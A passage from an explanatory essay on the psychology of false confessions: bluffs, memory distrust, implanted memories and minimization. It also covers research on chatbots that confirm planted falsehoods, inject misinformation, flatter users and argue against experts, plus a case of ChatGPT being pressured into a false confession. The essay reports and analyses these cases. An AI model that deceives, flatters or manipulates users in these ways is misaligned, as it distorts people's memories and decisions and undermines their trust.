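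Of the innocent students who confessed after the bluff, 88% said it had influenced them, but so did 75% of the innocent students who refused. Some reasoned that the recording made it safe to sign, and others that it made it safe to wait. A bluff seems to give innocent people a reason to hold out as well as a reason to give in, though in these experiments the reason to give in more often prevailed.

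John E. Reid and Associates' *Research Review* objects that no authority on interrogation recommends the scenario Perillo and Kassin set up, and that the scenario ignored the legal rules police have to follow. The company has a commercial interest, but it is right to look at the details. In the cheating experiment, the experimenter told students who refused at first that they obviously wouldn't be in trouble if the video cleared them. That comes close to saying a false confession would do no harm, and it may account for part of the 50%. It can't account for the results of the two computer-crash experiments, in which the experimenter gave no such assurance. Interrogation manuals, including Reid's own, have also recommended props such as case files to make a bluff more convincing.

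### When people stop trusting their memory

The students who gave in to a bluff still knew what they had done. In an internalised false confession, the suspect loses that certainty. Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith proposed in 1982 that this happens when people come to distrust their own memory so deeply that they rely on other people's accounts instead. Psychologists call this *memory distrust*.

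Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old from Connecticut, came home one night in 1973 to find his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a polygraph, which they described as infallible. At first he said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still, he described a vivid but false memory of slashing his mother's throat with a razor. A court convicted him, but he was freed and cleared not long afterwards.

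Reilly's second statement is an inference. He had no memory of the killing at that point and was reasoning from what the police had told him. Researchers who have compared internalised confessions find that they tend to unfold in this order. The investigator presents evidence that seems indisputable, and the suspect supposes that he or she must have forgotten or repressed the event. The suspect then makes an admission in words such as "I must have". Only after this do some suspects begin to picture the act and mistake what they imagine for a memory.

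Police in California questioned 14-year-old Michael Crowe several times about the stabbing of his sister Stephanie and confronted him with false evidence, including the result of a "voice stress" test, which nobody has validated as a lie detector. He inferred that he was guilty and told them he knew that he had done it, but not how. Prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found Stephanie's blood on a local drifter's clothes.

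Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer to call such confessions "persuaded", because the belief is often shaky and fades once the pressure ends. In other cases it lasted much longer. In Iceland in the 1970s, police held six people in solitary confinement and questioned them at length about two assumed murders. All six confessed falsely, and courts convicted them. Five came to deeply distrust their memories, and their belief in their guilt lasted from a month to several years.

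Solitary confinement may help explain the difference, since it cut the suspects off from anyone who could have told them their memories were sound. But a false belief can persist after the isolation ends. After a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, police told suspects that the evidence implicated them, a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories, and four of them confessed. When DNA cleared the group 20 years later, two still had vivid "memories" of taking part in the killing.

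These cases show how far the process can go, but the suspects had also been through confinement, fear and exhaustion, so it is unclear how much of it the false evidence caused.

### Planting the memory of a crime

To test whether suggestion alone can produce such memories, psychologists tell volunteers about an event from childhood or adolescence that never took place, usually saying that a parent described it, and ask them to try to remember it. In the best-known example, the "lost in the mall" study of the 1990s, a quarter of participants came to report having been lost in a shopping centre as a child. In a larger replication by Murphy and colleagues, 35% did.

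Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter extended the method to crime in 2015. They told students that, according to their parents, they had committed a theft or an assault as teenagers and the police had become involved. Over three interviews, the interviewer mixed in true details about the student's life, encouraged the student to picture the scene, and suggested that most people can recover such memories if they try. Shaw and Porter classified 70% of the students as having formed a false memory of the crime. The students' accounts of the crime resembled their memories of real events in many ways.

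Kimberley Wade and colleagues disputed this figure in 2018. They recoded the students' accounts to separate remembering an event from accepting that it happened. Someone who says "I suppose I hit her, if my parents say so" has a false belief but has not reported a memory. Under this coding, fewer than a third of the students had a false memory of the crime, and many of the others accepted that it had happened but did not remember it.

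The lower figure agrees with the wider literature. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of eight implantation studies with 423 participants. The analysis applied one coding scheme to all eight studies and found false memories in 30.4% of participants and some acceptance of the event in another 23%. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the participant, the participant had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. The finding about photographs may seem surprising after Nash and Wade's results. Perhaps a picture supplies details that people would otherwise imagine for themselves, making the event easier to believe in but not easier to remember.

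Most of these counts come from researchers reading transcripts. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, an article on what expert witnesses can say about childhood memories, notes that the original study relied entirely on researchers' judgments. The replication also asked participants whether they thought the memory was real. Their answers matter more in court, where witnesses testify to what they believe.

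For memory researchers, the recoding removed more than half of an important effect. It makes less difference to the risk of false confession, because a suspect who believes the accusation may sign a confession without remembering anything. Before he described the razor, Reilly had already said that it looked as if he had done it. The distinction between believing and remembering may matter more afterwards, when a belief based on what a detective said can collapse once the suspect learns that it was false.

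### Misleading questions from a chatbot

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can distort what people remember. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, whose work since the 1970s established that misleading questions can alter an eyewitness's memory. The researchers showed 200 adults a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, 50 participants went almost directly to a memory test. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One question was about a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

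These 150 participants answered the same questions in one of three ways. Fifty filled in an online form. Another 50 answered an "AI police chatbot" that followed a fixed script and didn't comment on their answers. The last 50 talked to a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to respond to every answer. The researchers had prompted it to confirm answers that were correct or matched the planted falsehood, and to treat other answers as inconsistent with the evidence or with what most people had said. It usually added supporting details. When one participant agreed about the camera, it praised the answer and explained how useful footage of the robbers' car would be.

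The memory test then asked directly about the false details. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the researchers counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory. They repeated the test a week later with the 194 people who returned.

| Before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---:|---:|
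| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the five false details that people in each group accepted. People who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 1.82 on average, and the control group accepted 0.54. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, which is a different measure and could be much higher or lower.

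On the first day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the online form, so presenting the questions as a chat had little effect by itself. The feedback mattered, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which human interviewers increased false memories by confirming mistaken answers. The experiment did not test a chatbot that gave prewritten confirmations, so it can't show that a language model is better at producing false memories this way than a simple program would be. But a language model can fit a plausible confirmation to whatever the person says.

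One conversation closely resembled a false-evidence ploy. A participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, though none did. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match its records, which didn't exist, and added that only a small percentage of people had noticed the detail. That remark gave the participant a reason for not remembering the tattoo, as a blackout did for Tankleff and Gauger. In the test, the participant reported having seen it.

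The GPT-4 chatbot group's rate of false memories was more than three times the control group's at first, but less than twice a week later, because the control group's rate nearly doubled while the chatbot group's stayed level. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbot-induced memories may be more stable, and that people in the control and online-form groups later confused what they had seen with what they had heard or imagined. The first memory test may also have raised the control group's rate, since it asked everyone about a tattoo and the other false details.

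The researchers also report that the GPT-4 chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories compared with the control group, and that confidence was still higher a week later. But this measure partly reflects how many false memories people had. Any answer that counted as a false memory had a confidence score of at least 1 out of 3, yet the control group's average was only 0.475. The average could fall below 1 only if the researchers entered zeros where there was no false memory. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no more confident in them.

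The problem Wade and colleagues found in the crime study also applies here. Someone who had just heard from a police chatbot that its records listed a tattoo might choose "probably yes" without remembering one. Some of the 36.4% is probably acceptance of the claim rather than memory, and a single rating can't separate the two. The result still matters in practice, since a witness who accepts a false detail may repeat it to a detective or a jury.

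In a regression on personal characteristics, people who had used chatbots less, knew AI technology better or were more interested in crime appeared more susceptible. These were the only three significant results among 17 coefficients, and the first two suggest opposite effects of familiarity with AI, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings. Age, gender and education, the factors the researchers had named in advance, had no significant effect.

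### Later experiments with AI

In the first experiment, the chatbot confirmed errors that the questions had introduced. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the chatbot itself slips falsehoods into an ordinary discussion. The team, which again included Chan and Loftus, gave 180 people an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group then did nothing more. The others read an AI-written summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, and in each case the AI was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. The model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, according to Hedrih's report on the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation in conversations* (2026).

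Everyone then had to say which of 15 points, ten true and five false, had appeared in the original article. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, both statements can describe the same modest difference. The discussion had a larger effect than the summary, but it may also have led people to spend more time and attention on the false points.

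The confidence results differed from those in the robbery experiment. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot were the least confident of any group in what they remembered. The chatbot in the robbery experiment had congratulated people on their mistakes, while this one contradicted an article they had just read, and they seem to have become less sure of the article as a whole. This looks like a very mild form of memory distrust, but that is an inference, because nobody asked participants how much they trusted their own memory.

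The closest AI counterpart to Nash and Wade's doctored video is an experiment by the same group at the MIT Media Lab. Two hundred people looked at images and later saw either the same images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The last group had 2.05 times as many false recollections as the group that saw the original images again. None of the images was used to accuse a participant of anything, so the experiment concerns memory for what people have seen rather than what they have done.

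A false explanation can also change beliefs where no memory is involved. In a randomised trial, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people believed false information more when an AI system gave deceptive reasons for it than when they had no AI. These explanations act partly like evidence in an interrogation, because a listener who can't fault the argument has less reason to reject the claim.

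Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory and many of the same authors, and no independent team appears to have published a replication of the robbery experiment. The models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are several generations behind the systems people use in late 2026, and newer models might refuse such prompts more often or carry them out more convincingly. In the robbery and article experiments, the researchers arranged the deception themselves, so the results show what happens to people when a chatbot misleads them but don't measure how often chatbots do so without instructions.

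A chatbot that asks neutral questions may even improve a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory in later investigative interviews*, Dando and Adam (2025) had mock witnesses give a first account to the chatbot, which asked brief, systematic questions like those police ask at the scene. This improved their memory in a later, in-depth interview with a person. Recalling an event soon afterwards can strengthen memory, as long as the questions don't introduce false information.

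None of these AI experiments tested whether a false claim can lead to a false confession. The participants were witnesses or readers, and nobody accused them of wrongdoing. The idea that a chatbot could use invented evidence to persuade people that they did something they didn't do is an inference from the work of Kassin and Kiechel and of Nash and Wade. It is most plausible for small acts that people could easily forget, such as approving a payment or agreeing to a change weeks earlier, when no email or bank statement settles the matter.

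### Invented evidence used on ChatGPT

In 2026, Paul Heaton used the method to interrogate a chatbot. Heaton is the academic director of the University of Pennsylvania law school's Quattrone Center, which studies the fairness of criminal justice. He spent a weekend trying to make ChatGPT confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts, The Intercept reported. ChatGPT had done neither and had no means of doing so.

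Heaton used tactics from the Reid technique, beginning with bargaining and pressure. He told ChatGPT that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, but it kept replying, correctly, that the act was impossible. He then invented evidence, claiming that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a design flaw that had made the hacking possible. ChatGPT's replies became less firm. By Heaton's account, they indicated that the accusation was impossible but that ChatGPT could not disprove his claims.

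Finally, Heaton offered to draft a statement, as police often do, and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it. According to the statement, an OpenAI investigation had found that a system linked to the chat had sent unauthorised messages because of a design flaw. It also included the words "I accept this conclusion" and an offer to help prevent a recurrence.

The statement does not describe the supposed hacking. It accepts a finding that Heaton had attributed to the company that built the system, so it resembles Reilly's remark that it looked as if he had done it, but only in wording. Unlike Reilly, who had a memory of that night to lose, ChatGPT had no record of events outside the conversation to check the claim against. Language models also have a known tendency to agree with their users, which could produce the same text without anything like doubt.

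ChatGPT's false confession is poor evidence about how people would behave. Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT doesn't suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep, and asked who could be safe if even a chatbot can be brought to confess falsely. But a chatbot can have other weaknesses that people lack. ChatGPT also faced no penalty for confessing, whereas a murder suspect may lose decades of freedom.

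The test was also a single informal trial. The article doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, and Heaton tried one tactic after another in the same exchange, so the invented finding may have worked only because of what came before it or because of the negotiated wording. The test is most directly relevant to the reliability of chatbots, because a system that accepts a user's invented evidence may go on to confirm that user's mistakes, as the GPT-4 chatbot in the robbery experiment did when instructed to.

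## How sympathy and excuses work as unspoken promises

Unlike invented evidence, which makes denial look hopeless, sympathy makes the consequences of confessing look mild. American courts generally exclude a confession that police obtained by openly offering leniency, because an innocent person might accept the offer too. In Bram v. United States (1897), the Supreme Court also ruled out implied promises, "however slight". Yet courts usually allow minimization, the use of sympathy and excuses, which can imply the same offer. In *Trickery and deceit*, Kassin describes these implied promises as a way around the rules against coerced confessions.

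Judges have been inconsistent about when it is coercive to suggest that confessing will help a suspect. Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession*, a summary of research by Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste, gives two examples. In People v. Pugh (1951), the court held that it was coercive to tell a suspect it would be better to confess. In United States v. Mashburn (2005), the court found no coercive promise when an interrogator said that accepting responsibility was the only thing that would help.

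### Hearing a promise that nobody made

People routinely remember more than they were told. In memory experiments that Kassin and colleagues cite, people who read that a burglar went to a house often recalled that the burglar had broken in. Others heard that a flimsy shelf had weakened under a load of books, and recalled that it broke. This is called *pragmatic implication*. Listeners infer something that the speaker didn't strictly say, and may later remember it as part of the remark. Ordinary conversation depends on such inferences, since few people spell out everything they mean.

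The Reid manual gives investigators themes for minimizing different crimes. For workplace theft, for example, the investigator blames the employer for paying too little to support a family. Interrogation manuals tell investigators to play down only the moral seriousness of the act, not its legal seriousness. This advice protects suspects only if they distinguish between the two.

Kassin and McNall (1991), in *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, tested whether people infer a promise of leniency when a detective makes excuses for a suspect. Participants read one of three edited versions of a real murder suspect's interrogation. In the first, the detective promised leniency in return for a confession; in the second, he blamed the victim; and in the third, he did neither. Participants then estimated the suspect's sentence. Those who read the victim-blaming version expected a lighter sentence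 than those who read the third version, as if the detective had openly promised leniency.

Luke and Alceste (2020) looked more closely at how this happens in six experiments with 3,363 online participants. They separated moral excuses from "honesty themes", in which the interrogator insists that telling the truth will help. They reported the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

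Moral excuses made the crime seem less serious (d = 0.40), which lowered the sentence readers expected after a confession (d = 0.34), but readers did not think the detective had promised anything. The honesty theme, however, led them to infer that leniency would follow a confession (d = 0.60), and 46.2% mistook it for a direct promise. The term "unspoken promise" therefore fits the honesty theme better than it fits moral excuses.

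That route may be harder to block. Some participants also read a warning about promises of leniency or about minimization. The warnings corrected people's expectations after a direct promise but not after minimization, even when participants read that the tactic was a ploy and would not bring a lighter sentence. Someone who learns that a promise is worthless can disregard it, but it is probably harder to undo a change in how serious the crime seems.

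The inference also affects the advice people give. In *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room*, juvenile and adult readers alike were about three times as likely to recommend confessing when the interrogator stated or implied leniency as when leniency didn't come up.

The Reid manual denies that minimization in itself communicates leniency, and says that suspects who hear an offer are engaging in "wishful thinking". Kassin and colleagues answer that neutral readers, who have nothing to gain from a light sentence, draw the same inference. This is a good answer because it shows that the implication comes from the words and not only from the suspect's hopes. But a frightened suspect has more reason than a reader to look for an offer, so the experiments with readers could underestimate how strongly suspects infer one.

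### From expectation to confession

Expecting a lighter sentence doesn't necessarily make anyone confess. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) used the cheating design to test whether it does in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*. They recruited 330 students and analysed results from 296, half of whom were guilty of sharing an answer and half innocent.

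Each student sat in a small, bare, windowless room. An experimenter who didn't know whether the student was guilty said that the student and a partner had given the same wrong answer. He added that the professor was upset and might consider it cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession.

In the minimization condition, the experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. In the deal condition, he said that signing would probably settle things quickly, though the student would have to come back for another session without credit. He added that if the student refused, he would call in the professor, who would deal with the matter as he saw fit. He told students who were not offered the deal that he would call the professor whether they signed or not. If a student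 refused to sign, he repeated the script up to three more times.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Diagnosticity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 46 ÷ 6 = 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 72 ÷ 14 = 5.14 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 81 ÷ 18 = 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 87 ÷ 43 = 2.02 |

Sympathy and excuses, known as minimization, had about the same effect as an explicit offer of leniency, although courts usually allow minimization and forbid such offers. Minimization produced many more true confessions, which is why police value it. But it also tripled the rate of false ones, so diagnosticity, the ratio of the true confession rate to the false confession rate, fell by about two fifths. If half of all suspects were innocent, roughly one confession in nine would be false when interrogators used neither tactic, and one in three when they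 used both.

These ratios are imprecise because the groups were small. Each of the eight groups had about 37 students, so the 6% in the first row represents two people. One more false confession there would have cut the diagnosticity from 7.67 to between 5 and 6. Russano and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the tactics' effects on guilty and innocent students. The experiment shows clearly that both tactics produce more confessions, but it measures the loss of diagnosticity only roughly. Later work supports the finding that minimization endangers innocent people. In Catlin's meta-analysis, the odds of a false confession under minimization were 2.61 times those under direct questioning and 4.00 times those under information-gathering interviewing.

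Russano's minimization script also hinted that signing was in the student's interest. This comes close to an honesty theme, so the results don't isolate the effect of moral excuses.

Afterwards, the students rated how much pressure they had felt, from 0 to 10. Innocent students averaged 5.24 with minimization and 3.45 without it. Guilty students averaged 4.42 with it and 4.83 without it, not a significant difference. The sympathy was meant for someone who had broken the rule, and innocent students seem to have taken it as another sign that the experimenter had already decided they were guilty.

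Onlookers may miss this pressure. Fallon and Snook (2021), as summarised by Kassin and colleagues, found that people inferred leniency from minimization but still considered the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless. The researchers compared it to the Trojan horse. A judge or juror watching a recorded interrogation is in much the same position as these participants, and may think the officer is being kind even when an innocent suspect felt pressured.

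Vallano and colleagues (2022) found that minimization was particularly effective at producing confessions when the interviewer had first built rapport, a relationship of ease and trust. Every student in Russano's experiment had a short rapport-building session first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the excuses from the effect of the relationship.

### Small parts in a terrible crime

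The confessions in the Central Park jogger case fit this account. According to Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), the five boys were aged 14 to 16 and confessed within 72 hours of the rape and beating of the jogger. Each boy described the others as the main attackers, gave himself a smaller part, and expected to be released once he had confessed. Matias Reyes, a convicted serial rapist and murderer, later confessed to acting alone, and DNA from semen and hair at the scene confirmed his guilt.

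Three other New York boys confessed to killing a subway token clerk in 1995. One called himself a "watch out", another a "lookout" and the third a "backup", and none of them admitted to taking the lead. They spent 27 years in prison before being cleared.

An innocent person who invents a role in a crime can make it large or small, and these boys chose roles that must have seemed to carry few consequences. The cases don't prove that minimization was the cause, since real accomplices also play down their part. Police in both cases also had several suspects, which gave them the leverage that Welner and colleagues describe.

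Suspects who are offered sympathy and excuses can badly misjudge the consequences of confessing. In Wisconsin, a detective told Brendan Dassey, the teenager in the documentary series *Making a Murderer*, that it wasn't his fault and that he had done nothing wrong. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, Dassey asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project. His guilt remains disputed, so his case is not a proven false confession, but his question shows how little he thought he had given up.

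### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots also give people excuses, often without aiming to get anything from them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side on 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

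In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, people whose actions it had endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

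This is almost the opposite of minimization, in which an interrogator excuses an act so that the suspect will admit it. These chatbots gave people a reason to admit less. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those the chatbots had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Cheng's experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios, and a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from Cheng's, but the results suggest that comparison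 with a disapproving chatbot may exaggerate the effect of agreement.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with another person and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one prompted to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

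The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chat did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the ordinary model to push people apart.

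Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that users take useful information from the advice and discount the flattery they have come to expect. They also tested whether flattery makes unwelcome advice easier to accept, and found no sign that it does. Their results may not apply to personal quarrels, because a model can add facts and calculations to a question about investments but has only one side's account of an argument between friends. For political opinions, they cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes toward four polarised issues, though deliberately sycophantic or contrary models sometimes did.

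The clearest longer-term evidence is about relationships. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

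The drop in satisfaction is small, but friends and family are the people most likely to tell someone that a chatbot has misled them. Police weaken this safeguard by questioning a suspect alone, and a chatbot might weaken it just by being easier to talk to. The trial did not test whether people became easier to mislead.

### A friendly tone

Agreement and warmth are easy to confuse. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that sycophancy consistently went together with perceived empathy. Cheng and colleagues separated agreement from warmth by varying the tone of replies while keeping the content the same. In their experiment, 804 people read replies about imagined conflicts. Whether the reply endorsed the user strongly affected how right people felt, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect.

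Warmth had more effect on factual questions in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). A chatbot answered six difficult questions for 199 people and got three wrong. Half saw plain answers, and the others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could check the web. The warm style increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because people were less certain in those cases.

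*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by the same three researchers, came closest to testing warmth in a system with an aim of its own. In the study, 407 people in Britain read experts' advice on a budget for flood risks in a fictional city. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. On its own, a warm tone made the assistant less persuasive. The warm assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral one did. Warmth did not significantly change trust.

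Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, whatever the tone, so the arguments evidently accounted for most of the change. The researchers suggest that praise may have revealed an intention to persuade. That would fit an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026), cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which agreement increased trust in AI when it came without flattery. The explanation is untested, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

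Training a model to sound warm may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary replies. On factual and medical questions, the share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Three of the models retrained on cold, concise replies did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. A warm model may therefore comfort a distressed user while giving them less accurate information, even if nobody intended to mislead them.

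### When sympathy becomes a tactic

A sycophantic chatbot follows the user's opinion, whereas an interrogator who minimizes contradicts the suspect on the key question of whether they committed the crime and sympathises about everything else. A test that counts how often a chatbot agrees with its users would therefore miss one that used sympathy to move them towards a hidden objective, because such a chatbot might disagree with them quite often.

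Minimization is harmful because its sympathy implies leniency that the officer has no power to promise and could not lawfully offer aloud. The sympathy is also reserved for someone who did the act, so an innocent suspect can accept it only by confessing. Warmth itself can't be the problem, because interviewers who want an accurate account also build rapport, and a good one can stay just as friendly after a denial.

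The same distinction would apply to a chatbot. Suppose a customer complains to a company's chatbot about a subscription they don't recognize. The chatbot says that lots of people forget signing up, that nobody is blaming the customer, and that confirming the order is the simplest way to sort things out. All of this could be true, but a customer who never signed up might infer that confirming is harmless, and so give up the right to a refund.

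This example is an inference from the interrogation research. In the flood experiment, the assistant had a position to argue and praised people's questions, but it offered no excuses or hints about what would happen if they agreed. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied used emotional appeals, but only to keep people chatting. Neither experiment combined an accusation with an excuse and a suggestion that confessing was the sensible thing to do, as Russano's study did.

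Vallano's finding on rapport is a reason to test that combination after long use as well as in a first conversation. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory of their earlier chats.

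## How the questioner's goal shapes the conversation

An interrogator who offers a suspect excuses has usually decided already that the suspect did it. Schell Leugers and colleagues (2026), who studied police officers' experiences in six European countries, write that in accusatorial questioning, interrogators use the interview to build a case for prosecution rather than to find out everything that happened. This aim affects which questions the interrogator asks, how the suspect behaves, and how much the answers are worth as evidence.

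### A presumption that confirms itself

The presumption of guilt often begins with a judgment that the suspect is lying. Since such judgments are barely more accurate than guesses, investigators often start with the wrong belief. The interrogation could correct the mistake if innocent suspects came across as innocent when they explained themselves.

In what psychologists call *behavioural confirmation*, a person's expectation about someone changes how they treat that person, and the treatment brings out behaviour that seems to justify the expectation. For example, an investigator who presumes guilt asks harsher questions, the suspect becomes defensive, and the investigator takes the defensiveness as a sign of guilt.

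*Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003) tested this loop with 104 psychology students in 52 pairs. One student in each pair played a suspect, who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft, and the other played the interrogator. The researchers led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and others that most were innocent. They randomly assigned 13 pairs to each of the four combinations of guilt and expectation, so an interrogator's expectation was unrelated to whether the suspect was guilty.

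In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They pressed especially hard when the suspect was innocent.

The researchers then played recordings to 78 other students, who heard only the interrogator, only the suspect, or both. These listeners rated suspects as more defensive, and as somewhat more guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. Guilty and innocent suspects were balanced across the groups, so the interrogators' behaviour must have caused the difference in ratings, and the listeners apparently didn't allow enough for it.

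The experiment had only thirteen pairs per group, and the effect on perceived guilt was modest. The interrogators were untrained students with no career at stake and no victim to consider. A detective might question more skillfully but also have more reason to stick with a theory of the case. The experiment supports each step of the loop, but it measured pressure and impressions rather than false confessions.

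Innocent suspects faced the most pressure. To an interrogator who is sure of their guilt, a firm and plausible denial sounds like a stubborn lie. Kassin writes in *On the Psychology of Confessions* that innocent suspects draw highly confrontational interrogations "despite or because of their denials". They also tend to give up their legal rights, trusting that their innocence will be obvious.

A chatbot could set off the same loop if its instructions contained a presumption about the user. Suppose a company tells its customer-service chatbot that most people who ask for refunds are lying. The chatbot might ask more suspicious questions, an honest customer might give irritated or guarded answers, and an employee reading the transcript might find the customer evasive. This is an inference from the student experiment. Researchers could test it with almost the same design by varying what they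 tell the chatbot and asking people to judge only the customer's side of the transcript.

### Details that only the culprit could know

In April 1964, police in Brooklyn questioned George Whitmore Jr., a 19-year-old with no criminal record, for more than 20 hours. He signed a 61-page confession to the murders of Janice Wylie and Emily Hoffert, two young women killed in their Manhattan apartment the previous August. The confession included details of the apartment and the killings. Detectives also said that a photograph from Whitmore's wallet showed Wylie.

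The photograph showed a different woman, from New Jersey. Witnesses remembered seeing Whitmore in New Jersey on the day of the murders, and a court later convicted another man, Richard Robles. In Miranda v. Arizona (1966), the Supreme Court cited Whitmore's case as a conspicuous example of a false confession.

Whitmore had never been in the apartment, so he could not have remembered what was in it, but the police knew the scene well. *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?* (Alceste, Jones and Kassin, 2020) uses the term *contamination* for an interrogator divulging privileged information to a suspect. An interrogator can do this without meaning to. Asking "Where did you leave the knife?" reveals that there was a knife, and showing a photograph of the scene reveals much more. Suspects can also pick up details from news reports or local rumours.

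In the last stage of a Reid interrogation, the investigator works to get a full narrative, and each correction or leading question can add another accurate detail. This process, called contamination, turns a bare admission into a convincing story. Jurors who hear only the finished confession can't tell which details came from the suspect, and may reason that only the culprit could have known them.

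Police can also mistake false confessions for true ones. In the study by Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, prison inmates gave both true confessions and invented ones. Students were generally better than police investigators at telling them apart, though the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe a confession. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that half the confessions were false. This removed the investigators' bias towards guilt but did not make them more accurate.

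Chan's robbery experiment comes close to showing contamination by a chatbot. Its questions mentioned a security camera and a car that did not exist, and some participants later reported them. If a detective had taken those details from a mistaken police file, the witnesses' answers would have seemed to confirm the file independently. That last step is an inference that no one has tested.

### What a confession is worth

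Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For a confession, it can be written with odds:

odds of guilt after a confession = odds of guilt before it × (confession rate among the guilty ÷ confession rate among the innocent)

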